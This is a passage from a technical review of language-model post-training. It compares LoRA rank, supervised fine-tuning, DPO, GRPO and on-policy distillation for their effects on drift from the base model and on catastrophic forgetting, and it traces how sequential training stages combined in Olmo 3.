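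GRPO lowered the effective rank at every learning rate. Supervised fine-tuning raised it at moderate learning rates, which also gave the best results for the models that it improved. These changes in rank fit the finding that supervised fine-tuning makes more use of extra rank.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues changed supervised fine-tuning into GRPO one step at a time. Replacing the demonstrations with the model's own correct answers left the pattern much the same. The pattern changed when they subtracted the average reward for each prompt. Adding online sampling and the other parts of GRPO made little further difference. They argue that subtracting the average cancels much of what the responses to a prompt have in common, so the differences between them drive the update.

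### Does a lower rank keep the policy closer to the reference?

Low rank may reduce drift in ordinary training, but it doesn't bound the KL divergence by itself. For a single-layer model, Rottman and colleagues derive a bound of roughly x × eˣ, where x is the product of two factors. The first is (2√r + √m + √n)², where r is the rank and the matrix has m rows and n columns. The second depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, raising the rank from 4 to 128 increases the first factor by only about 30%, while doubling the number of steps more than doubles the second. The derivation assumes that A and B both start with random values, whereas standard LoRA starts B at zero.

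Rank had a larger effect in their experiments than this calculation suggests. They used GRPO to train Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K for 300 steps. Adapters of rank 64 and above ended with about ten times the KL divergence of those of rank 16 and below. The additional divergence brought little benefit. Without a KL penalty, the Qwen model scored between 75.6% and 77.6% on GSM8K at every rank.

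In one comparison on Gemma-3-1B, a rank-16 adapter stayed about ten times closer to the reference policy in KL divergence than full fine-tuning did, whether or not the objective included a KL penalty. Without the penalty, full fine-tuning's reward collapsed to zero, while the adapter's reward stayed just below 4.

These results support using rank as a rough way to limit drift, but they don't isolate its effect. The experiments used fixed training settings and one random seed. If full fine-tuning and LoRA used the same learning rate, the adapter would have moved less partly because LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times higher. That rate might also have been too high for full fine-tuning, which could explain the collapse. A longer run or a larger α could move even a low-rank adapter much further from the reference.

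### Do adapters forget less?

Models that stay closer to the base model tend to keep more of their earlier abilities, so we might expect LoRA to reduce forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier findings. Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning but also learned less of the new task. Shuttleworth and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA often forgot less, but with some settings, adapters developed strong new directions poorly aligned with those of the pretrained weights, and these caused more forgetting.

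*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports the largest recent advantage for LoRA. Pandey trained BERT-base, an older model that classifies text and does not write responses, on four language tasks in turn. On average, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But the fully fine-tuned model had higher final accuracy, at 64.5% against 59.5%, because it had learned the tasks better initially.

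Pandey attributes the reduced forgetting mainly to freezing most of the model. Forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the parameters were frozen, and training only the final classifier also caused little forgetting. His runs used the same learning rate for both methods, so LoRA may have caused less forgetting partly because the LoRA models were undertrained.

A model can lose abilities even when its original weights are frozen, because the adapter changes how those weights act together. Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with ordinary rank-16 adapters, and its accuracy on common-sense questions fell substantially, to 60.9%. Their method, LaLoRA, estimates which adapter weights most affect performance on general data and penalises changes to them. It kept common-sense accuracy at 64.9% and reached 24.0% on GSM8K, close to the 24.8% reached with ordinary adapters.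 A simple penalty on all changes to the adapter preserved slightly more common-sense accuracy but reduced GSM8K accuracy to 18.4%. Even at the same rank, then, the results depended on which weights were protected.

LoRA may no longer forget less than full fine-tuning when it learns as much. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports one comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B in which both methods learned about the same amount. Forgetting on the medical test MedQA was 50.4% with LoRA and 46.5% with full fine-tuning. On MMLU, it was 20.1% with LoRA and 21.4% with full fine-tuning.

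LoRA can also learn less and forget more than full fine-tuning. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), it learned less from clinical guidelines and lost more of the model's other abilities, especially instruction-following. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) found that after nine passes over the data, training a rank-8 adapter had reduced coding performance more than full fine-tuning had. The paper suggests that reasoning models may be unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights.

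These results suggest that models trained with LoRA often forget less because they learn less or change less, and that this depends on the training settings. They do not show that a low rank will always prevent forgetting.

### What a smaller reachable set means for each objective

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a KL divergence whose first argument is the data distribution, so an adapter that cannot match the data tends to cover the demonstrations, even if it also gives probability to responses that nobody demonstrated. This mismatch grows when the dataset is larger or more varied, and the adapter then needs a higher rank.

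In RLHF, where the policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, a restricted policy can do well on the objective while omitting some good responses. A rank-one adapter may be able to make D nearly certain on many prompts but still be unable to reproduce the target's mixture of B, C and D on each one. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it preserves as many different answers as full fine-tuning. Unlike a KL penalty, a low rank also doesn't limit drift directly.

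Training a restricted policy with DPO forces a compromise between the comparisons in the dataset, as in Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter example. An adapter with many directions has more ways to fit all the comparisons, but the number of directions it needs depends on the prompts and the reward.

Low rank does not solve DPO's problem with unanimous labels either, since a rank-one adapter can keep widening the gap between two logits by increasing b. It can also reproduce the fall in the probability of preferred responses that Razin and colleagues observed, because moving the hidden embedding in one direction is enough to cause it.

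## Why does reinforcement learning usually forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

A model trained on a new task often gets worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training that barely changes the model causes almost no forgetting, so a fair comparison of two methods measures how much forgetting each causes for the same gain on the new task.

Shenfeld and colleagues made that comparison in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and requests that require calling a software tool. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The supervised runs used the same prompts with demonstrations, which for mathematics and chemistry were correct answers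 from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including ones for general knowledge, instruction-following and coding. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

The researchers trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings. The supervised runs varied the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. The researchers kept only the runs within two accuracy points of the best trade-offs between new-task accuracy and scores on old benchmarks, and fitted a curve to them. With reinforcement learning, the old benchmark scores stayed nearly flat as accuracy on the new task rose. The scores fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old benchmarks. Supervised runs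 on chemistry with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed the same trade-off, so greater size did not help.

Gan and colleagues found the same ordering on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Supervised fine-tuning moved the model furthest and lowered its scores the most on two sets of arithmetic word problems, while GRPO largely preserved those scores.

### What predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. This took hundreds of training runs, so they used a small image classifier. In their task, ParityMNIST, any digit with the same parity as the one shown is a correct answer, so "0", "2" and "8" are all correct for a picture of a 4. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothes, then trained it further on parity alone and measured how much worse it got at recognising clothes. One supervised version labelled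 every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones.

The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained, where 1 is a perfect fit. "Start" is the network before the further training.

| Change between start and trained network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(start ‖ trained) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(trained ‖ start) on the new task | 0.93 |
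| Total variation, another distance between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activity | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Runs with reinforcement learning and with both sets of labels fell on one curve of forgetting against KL divergence, so also knowing the training method did not help predict forgetting.

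They also examined a proposal that reinforcement learning changes only a few weights. This was true in their runs, but only because the 16-bit number format rounds away very small updates. In 32-bit precision, the changes were no longer sparse and the models performed equally well. All the methods produced full-rank weight changes, so rank did not distinguish them either.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested supervised fine-tuning with different labels. For each image, they calculated the mixture of correct labels closest to the starting network's own output, which is the filtered model. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that a supervised loss can preserve old abilities if its target is close enough to the starting network's output.

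The fit was weaker for the language models (R² = 0.71). The researchers attribute the unexplained variance to noisy measurements, and they say they don't know the mechanism by which a larger shift on the new task worsens performance on old ones.

### How on-policy training stays close

A policy gradient has the largest effect on responses the model already gives often. In the running example, if a check passes B, C and D, training mostly moves probability from A to B. Demonstrations can pull the model towards any correct response, even one it rarely gives. The table compares four policies that are each correct 99% of the time.

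| Policy | KL(policy ‖ base) |
|---|---|
| Closest possible | 0.6 |
| Exact policy gradient, no penalty | 0.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 70% B and 30% D | 1.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on D alone | 2.9 |

The theorem in *RL's Razor* states that policy gradient training converges to the representable, always-correct policy that is closest to the starting policy, as measured by KL(policy ‖ start). The proof treats training as alternating between keeping only the correct responses from the current policy and fitting the policy to them. It assumes a finite set of responses, a reward of 0 or 1, and policies that form an exponential family, which roughly means that the logits are linear in the parameters. It also assumes that at least one policy in the family is always correct and that any errors from incomplete fitting steps add up to a finite total.

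Real training breaks several of these assumptions. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family. A standard language model also gives every wrong answer some probability, so it can approach perfect accuracy but never reach it. Ordinary training takes only a small step toward the filtered responses before sampling again, which is why the second row of the table, where B has gained relative to C, differs from the first. The theorem therefore describes a tendency to stay close to the original model, and real runs can end some distance from the nearest solution.

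The theorem is also about minimising KL(trained ‖ start), while the best predictor of forgetting was KL(start ‖ trained). The two directions of KL divergence gave similar results on the digits but can differ greatly elsewhere.

### Separating the data source from the reward

The four objectives compared in the first section help to separate these effects. On the chemistry task, learning only from the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did, while SimPO led to forgetting much like that of supervised fine-tuning, despite using negative examples. The protection therefore did not come from penalising mistakes. But the outside answers differed from the on-policy ones both in being written by another model and in staying fixed during training.

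In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested these differences separately. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction-following, general knowledge and Countdown. One supervised version used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and another used correct answers from the starting model itself. The table gives results for training on general knowledge. "Loss" is the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points, and KL is KL(start ‖ trained).

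| Training | Loss, Llama 1B | KL, Llama 1B | Loss, Qwen 1.5B | KL, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, own answers | 34.6 | 39.3 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| Supervised, larger model's answers | 28.9 | 48.4 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| GRPO | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Training a model on its own earlier answers did not reduce forgetting. This seems to conflict with the digit experiment, because a model's own correct answers are samples from the filtered model, which was the best training target in that experiment. The likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues sampled only five responses per prompt, while a language model has vastly more possible responses than the ten possible labels for a digit. The 200-token response in the first section had a probability of 0.018, so a model that learned to repeat it every time would have a KL divergence of 4.0 from the model that wrote it. The filtered model's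 divergence is only 0.69 when the starting model is right half the time. The earlier answers also become less typical of the model as it changes during training.

When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass over the data, supervised fine-tuning matched the accuracy of training on the larger model's answers and caused little or no forgetting. They tested this on two Qwen models and two tasks. The result suggests that samples need to be fairly recent, but not new at every step.

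Removing the KL penalty from GRPO had little effect on forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction-following. Reinforcement learning also did not forget less simply because it learned less. On Countdown, GRPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on other tasks, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 25.5 points and lowered performance on other tasks by 36.4 points.

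The same experiments weaken the case for a link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52 across all the models, methods and tasks compared. In the table, Qwen lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0, while Llama lost almost nothing at 4.1. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

### Why mode-seeking can protect old abilities

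Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a divergence in which the model's distribution comes first. In the first section's example, that order favoured the narrow distribution, so reinforcement learning might seem more likely than supervised fine-tuning to abandon old behaviour. Chen and colleagues examined this using bell curves on a line, with a large peak for old knowledge and a small one for the new task.

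When the policy was a single bell curve, training with the model first caused more forgetting, as expected. By the time the policy's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.70 with the model first and by 0.64 with the target first. The result reversed when the policy had two peaks, one already near the old knowledge and one some way from the new target. Training with the model first moved the second peak to the target and left the first largely unchanged. Training with the target first reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12, because the training samples came only from the new task and pulled probability towards it.

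Part of this contrast comes from whether each objective's target includes the old behaviour. According to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), target-first training on new data alone drives the weight of the old peak to zero, while model-first training preserves it if the target includes the old behaviour. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new target was far from the starting policy. These simulations place old and new behaviour in one distribution, as if they were competing answers to the same prompt. But when a model trained on chemistry forgets how to write code, its answers change on prompts that never appeared in training, which can happen only through shared weights.

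### What demonstrations teach besides the answer

"4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the demonstrator's preference among them. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that learning such a preference can by itself cause forgetting, even if every demonstration is correct.

Their model is a linear classifier that outputs its highest-scoring token. Suppose a teacher always writes "Yes" when the answer is yes, but alternates between "No" and "no" when it isn't. Supervised fine-tuning gives "Yes" an extra boost over other ways of saying yes, but neither form of "no" gets a similar boost. Some of this boost carries over to prompts that resemble the new task's, including ones where the answer is no. If "Yes" already scored almost as high as the correct answer on one of those prompts,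 the model can now output "Yes" instead. A reward for correctness is the same for both forms of "no", so it doesn't create this imbalance.

The proof assumes that both methods start from a model that performs the old task perfectly and is equally likely to use any style. It uses exact average updates, and it guarantees forgetting only for a limited period of training. Real models start out much more likely to use some wordings than others, and policy gradients widen the gap in probability between more common and less common correct answers. The theorem's finding that reinforcement learning forgets nothing is therefore unlikely to hold exactly in practice.

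The theory fits evidence that the choice of demonstrator matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test outside the training task, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base even did better than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

### On-policy distillation

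Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which many tasks lack. On-policy distillation replaces it with a teacher model. The student writes a response, and the teacher gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. The usual score for a token is

log( teacher's probability / student's probability )

If the student gave its chosen token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the token's score is −3.9. A token scores zero if both models give it the same probability. These scores therefore identify which steps went wrong, whereas a single reward for the whole response would only indicate that something did.

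Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that a student model trained only on its teacher's text isn't trained on the situations that follow its own mistakes, so an early error can take it further and further from its training data. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text instead. Yiran's notes on the post list a score of 70% on AIME 2024 for a Qwen3-8B model trained this way, up from 60% after supervised fine-tuning and close to the 68% listed for reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning would have needed an estimated 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach 70%.

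The teacher can even be the same model as the student. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, put a demonstration in the teacher's prompt and left it out of the student's. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without the demonstrations and 100% with them. The demonstrations included the solutions, so the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found them all valid. The teacher's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. A model trained this way on three skills in turn kept each skill while learning the next, whereas a model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning did not.

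Their derivation puts the student first in the KL divergence, but they got the best results with the teacher first. The source of the responses therefore seems to matter more here than which model comes first in the divergence. Jin, Min and colleagues show in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that putting the student first reduces the variety of the student's responses and gives unstable signals when the teacher is uncertain.

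On-policy distillation can still cause forgetting. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) independently varied the source of the responses, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. On a version of Countdown, a higher learning rate increased forgetting whether the student or the teacher generated the responses.

### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

Researchers also disagree about how well each method handles new versions of the training task. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared the two on a card game and a visual navigation task. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning learned the training rules but failed when the rules changed, while what models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to new rules and new images. The reinforcement learning runs started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which it needed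 to produce answers in a stable format.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and traced it to the prompts. They used the same card game, in which players combine card values to make 24, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Every Sokoban training prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". On test prompts that told the model to use numbers instead, accuracy rose briefly during training and then fell to nearly zero.

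To find out why, the researchers built a fake test that asked for numbers but accepted only the original words. The models did almost as well on it as on the ordinary task. They could still solve the puzzles but now ignored the instructions, which had never changed in training. Early in training the models had followed the new instructions well, so their apparent failure to generalise was largely forgetting.

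Assigning random words to the four moves in each training example greatly improved performance under new instructions. Keeping the model close to its starting point helped less. Harder puzzles required training on written-out reasoning as well as the random words. With both, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on these benchmarks. But Lin and colleagues obtained the reasoning from a model they had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same task, so the result does not show that supervised fine-tuning could have done this without reinforcement learning.

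Broader data do not reliably prevent forgetting either. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal data with training on a general instruction dataset. The general data slightly increased forgetting in mathematics and reasoning and modestly reduced instruction-following, but preserved output formats better.

### When reinforcement learning forgets too

Most of these experiments train a model on one new task. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that the model was unlikely to have seen. The first two numeric columns show average accuracy on the five tasks. The last shows the average score on other benchmarks, which was 59.5 before training.

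| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | not given |
| GSPO, a related algorithm | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

Reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised fine-tuning but still lost a lot. Luo and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty measures drift in the wrong place, because it compares policies on prompts from the current task. They prove that the fall in reward on an old task is at most

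reward range × √( response length × average KL per token / 2 )

where the divergence is KL(old policy ‖ current policy) on the old task's prompts. The bound is loose for long responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, 1,000 tokens and a divergence of only 0.001 per token, it allows a fall of 0.71. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization, does not compute this divergence. It notes which weights moved most during each task and penalises later changes to them.

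They describe the ordinary penalty as ineffective against forgetting. It did reduce the average loss on this model from 10.9 points to 6.5, but it gave no consistent benefit across the three model sizes they tested. They also say *RL's Razor* attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to the KL penalty, but the reinforcement learning runs on language models in that paper used no KL penalty.

In another 2026 experiment, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even though it moved the model's outputs further from the starting model's, as measured by KL divergence. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept about 68% of the attention heads that had originally mattered for its answers, compared with 52%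 after supervised fine-tuning.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured the divergence on old tasks, not on the new one, so their result does not directly contradict *RL's Razor*. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so the reinforcement learning may have recovered some lost abilities as well as preserving others.

Supervised fine-tuning can avoid forgetting if its training data includes examples of the model's old behaviour. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a transformer with 2 million parameters on addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Adding examples that the model had generated before each new task to that task's training data eliminated forgetting, without a reward or the original training data.

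## What happens when the methods are applied in sequence?

Developers usually apply these methods in sequence, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. By 2024, the standard open recipe was supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects.

Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced and usually uses that model as its reference policy. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the post-training of OLMo 2, an open model with two reinforcement learning stages. In both, the KL penalty compares the policy with a frozen copy of the model that the stage started from.

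### How the stages combine

Suppose two stages with KL penalties each reach their ideal target. The first stage, with reward r₁ and coefficient β₁, ends at

p₁(y) = ref(y) × exp(r₁(y)/β₁) / Z₁

The second stage takes p₁ as its reference policy, so it ends at

p₂(y) = p₁(y) × exp(r₂(y)/β₂) / Z₂ = ref(y) × exp( r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂ ) / (Z₁Z₂)

The final model therefore reflects both rewards, and swapping the two stages would give the same result. If the second stage kept the original model as its reference policy, its target would be proportional to ref(y) × exp(r₂(y)/β₂), which would not depend on the first reward. Starting the second stage from p₁ would affect only the path training takes to that target.

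Suppose the running example has two stages, both with β = 1. The first stage uses the original rewards. The second stage rewards tidy formatting, with a reward of 1 for A and C and 0 for B and D.

| | Base model | After stage 1 | After stage 2, moving reference | After stage 2, base model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
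| D | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Average original reward | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The second stage, which trains formatting, undoes only part of the first stage's gain if the reference model moves. If the reference is fixed at the base model, the average score on the first stage's reward ends up lower than before any training, so developers who want a fixed reference have to include that reward in the second stage as well.

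A moving reference also lets drift build up. If the second stage repeats the first, the result is 8% A, 34% B, 17% C and 42% D, the same as one stage at β = 0.5. Each stage ends at a KL divergence of 0.20 from its own reference policy, but the final model's divergence from the base model is 0.80. After ten such stages, D would have more than 99.9% of the probability, although no single stage had a weak penalty.

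Supervised fine-tuning does not combine with other stages in this way, because its target does not depend on the starting model. A final supervised stage that fully reached its target would erase the effects of earlier rewards. Real runs stop well short of that, but this tendency is one reason to put supervised fine-tuning first.

### What a later stage can reward

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only behaviours that the model samples. If a behaviour has a probability of 0.001 per sample, only 1.6% of groups of 16 samples will include it. If supervised fine-tuning first raises that probability to 0.05, the share rises to 56%.

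The earlier stage also has to teach the model to finish its answers. In the rerun of OLMo 2, a response that did not end properly earned a reward of 0, even if its reasoning was correct.

Supervised fine-tuning can also make good responses too rare to reinforce. If the demonstrations always give B, and D's probability falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, a group of 16 samples will include D only 0.8% of the time. Even a very high reward for D would then make little difference. A very high success rate is also a problem, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group. If a model is right 99% of the time, all 16 answers will be correct in 85% of groups, and the rewards in those groups will provide no training signal.

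### Can reinforcement learning repair too much supervised fine-tuning?

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) followed two models through supervised fine-tuning and then PPO on the make-24 card game described earlier. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test of general ability.

| Accuracy under the changed rule | Best point during supervised fine-tuning | End of supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
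|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

Accuracy under the training rule rose throughout supervised fine-tuning, so ordinary test scores did not show the decline. Reinforcement learning recovered nearly all of what Qwen had lost and about three-quarters of what Llama had lost, but slightly reduced accuracy under the training rule. The paper puts Llama's recovery at 85%, which does not match the paper's own scores. It also concludes that reinforcement learning cannot repair severe overfitting, but the researchers had not yet done the runs that would test this, which they planned to start from several different checkpoints.

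In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) started reinforcement learning from checkpoints throughout Llama's supervised training, up to checkpoint 1,600. Reinforcement learning restored lost accuracy only when it started between about checkpoint 420 and checkpoint 1,200, where the model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of games under the training rule. They argue that PPO needs both successes and failures, and that too much supervised training also leaves the model with too little variety to explore.

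Reinforcement learning rarely beat the best supervised checkpoint. But the researchers identified that checkpoint by testing many checkpoints under the changed rule, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. A developer without such a test would not know when to stop supervised training.

They also fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on a public set of reasoning demonstrations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table shows the model's scores on other kinds of tests.

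| | Best supervised checkpoint | End of supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| Graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Average of six tests | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

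The average score regained about 85% of what it had lost. Instruction-following, which had fallen the most, hardly recovered, but the two knowledge scores rose above their earlier level and offset this in the average. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average regained only about a third of what it had lost.

Both papers attribute forgetting and recovery to rotations of the weight matrices' singular vectors, because the singular values hardly changed. When Jin, Lv and colleagues put the supervised model's singular vectors back into the final Llama model, accuracy under the changed rule fell from 16.2% to 10.6%. This is weak evidence that rotation plays a special role, because a matrix's singular values and vectors together determine the matrix. If the values are nearly the same, restoring the old vectors nearly restores the old weights.

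### Do good supervised scores predict good final scores?

Separate teams often run the supervised and reinforcement learning stages, and the first team may hand over its highest-scoring model. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice by training hundreds of models on mathematics, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. In one set of Llama models, the score after supervised fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after GRPO.

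Repeating the supervised data was one cause of the mismatch. Mistral-NeMo-12B's score after supervised training kept improving for up to four passes over the data, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. For Qwen3-4B, more supervised passes lowered the score after reinforcement learning, even though they had raised the score after supervised training well above the base model's. But with the same amount of computation, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, before and after reinforcement learning.

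Training on the shortest solutions raised supervised scores quickly, probably because those solutions resembled what the model already wrote, but it led to lower final scores than training on solutions of varied length.

Two other measurements, the loss on held-out demonstrations and pass@64, ranked the supervised models much better. A sharp rise in the loss was a bad sign. The table gives rank correlations with the final score, where 1 means an identical order.

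| Measured after supervised fine-tuning | Llama3-8B, varied training settings | Mistral-12B, varied training settings | Llama3-8B, varied examples | Mistral-12B, varied examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (pass@1) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | not comparable | not comparable |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 probably predicts results after GRPO because it measures whether a model can find a correct answer within 64 samples. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%. So does a model that solves every problem half the time, but its pass@64 is nearly 100%. GRPO relies on differences in reward between answers to the same problem, so it gets a training signal only from the second model, which gives a mixture of right and wrong answers on every problem.

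When Kopiczko and colleagues trained models for many passes over the data, scores and held-out loss rose together. Judged by that loss, their highest-scoring supervised models could be poor starting points for reinforcement learning. However, Kang and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they left Qwen out of the rankings because its final scores barely depended on the supervised stage.

### Olmo 3 stage by stage

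Few developers publish scores for every stage. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did so for Olmo 3, which it released on 20 November 2025 along with its data and intermediate models, as its announcement, Ai2's *Olmo 3*, describes. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, explain how they trained the 32-billion-parameter "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers:

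1. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning written mostly by other models.
2. DPO used 200,000 pairs. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred responses, and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones.
3. Reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction-following and chat. Automatic checks scored most responses, and a judge model scored chat. There was no KL penalty.

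Olmo 3 had 750 steps of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1, which followed in December, continued the same run to 2,300 steps.

| | Supervised | After DPO | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
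| Unfamiliar instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Facts about rare subjects (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Mathematics and logic scores improved at every stage, but some of DPO's gains did not last. DPO raised the chat score by 9.5 points, and reinforcement learning gradually reversed the whole gain. It also reversed DPO's gain on facts about rare subjects. The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, so its objective preserved DPO's changes only where the new rewards happened to favour them. The chat prompts in the training mixture probably limited the decline in chat scores. In a smaller experiment that rewarded only instruction-following, chat scores fell as instruction-following improved, while training on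 the full mixture kept both high.

How much each stage contributes depends on what the earlier ones taught. The "Instruct" version of the 32-billion-parameter model, which answers without long reasoning, scored 8.2 on AIME 2025 after supervised fine-tuning, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. The Think model had already learned from its demonstrations to reason at length, so it had less left to gain.

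Ettinger and colleagues also tried leaving stages out. On ten benchmarks, their 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead, and 74.1 with both. They say that reinforcement learning brings greater improvements after DPO. In these figures, it added slightly less after DPO (1.4 points) than without it (1.8 points), though it started from a higher score. Each figure comes from a single run. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a team member's account, likewise concludes that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning is enough on its own for models of this size.

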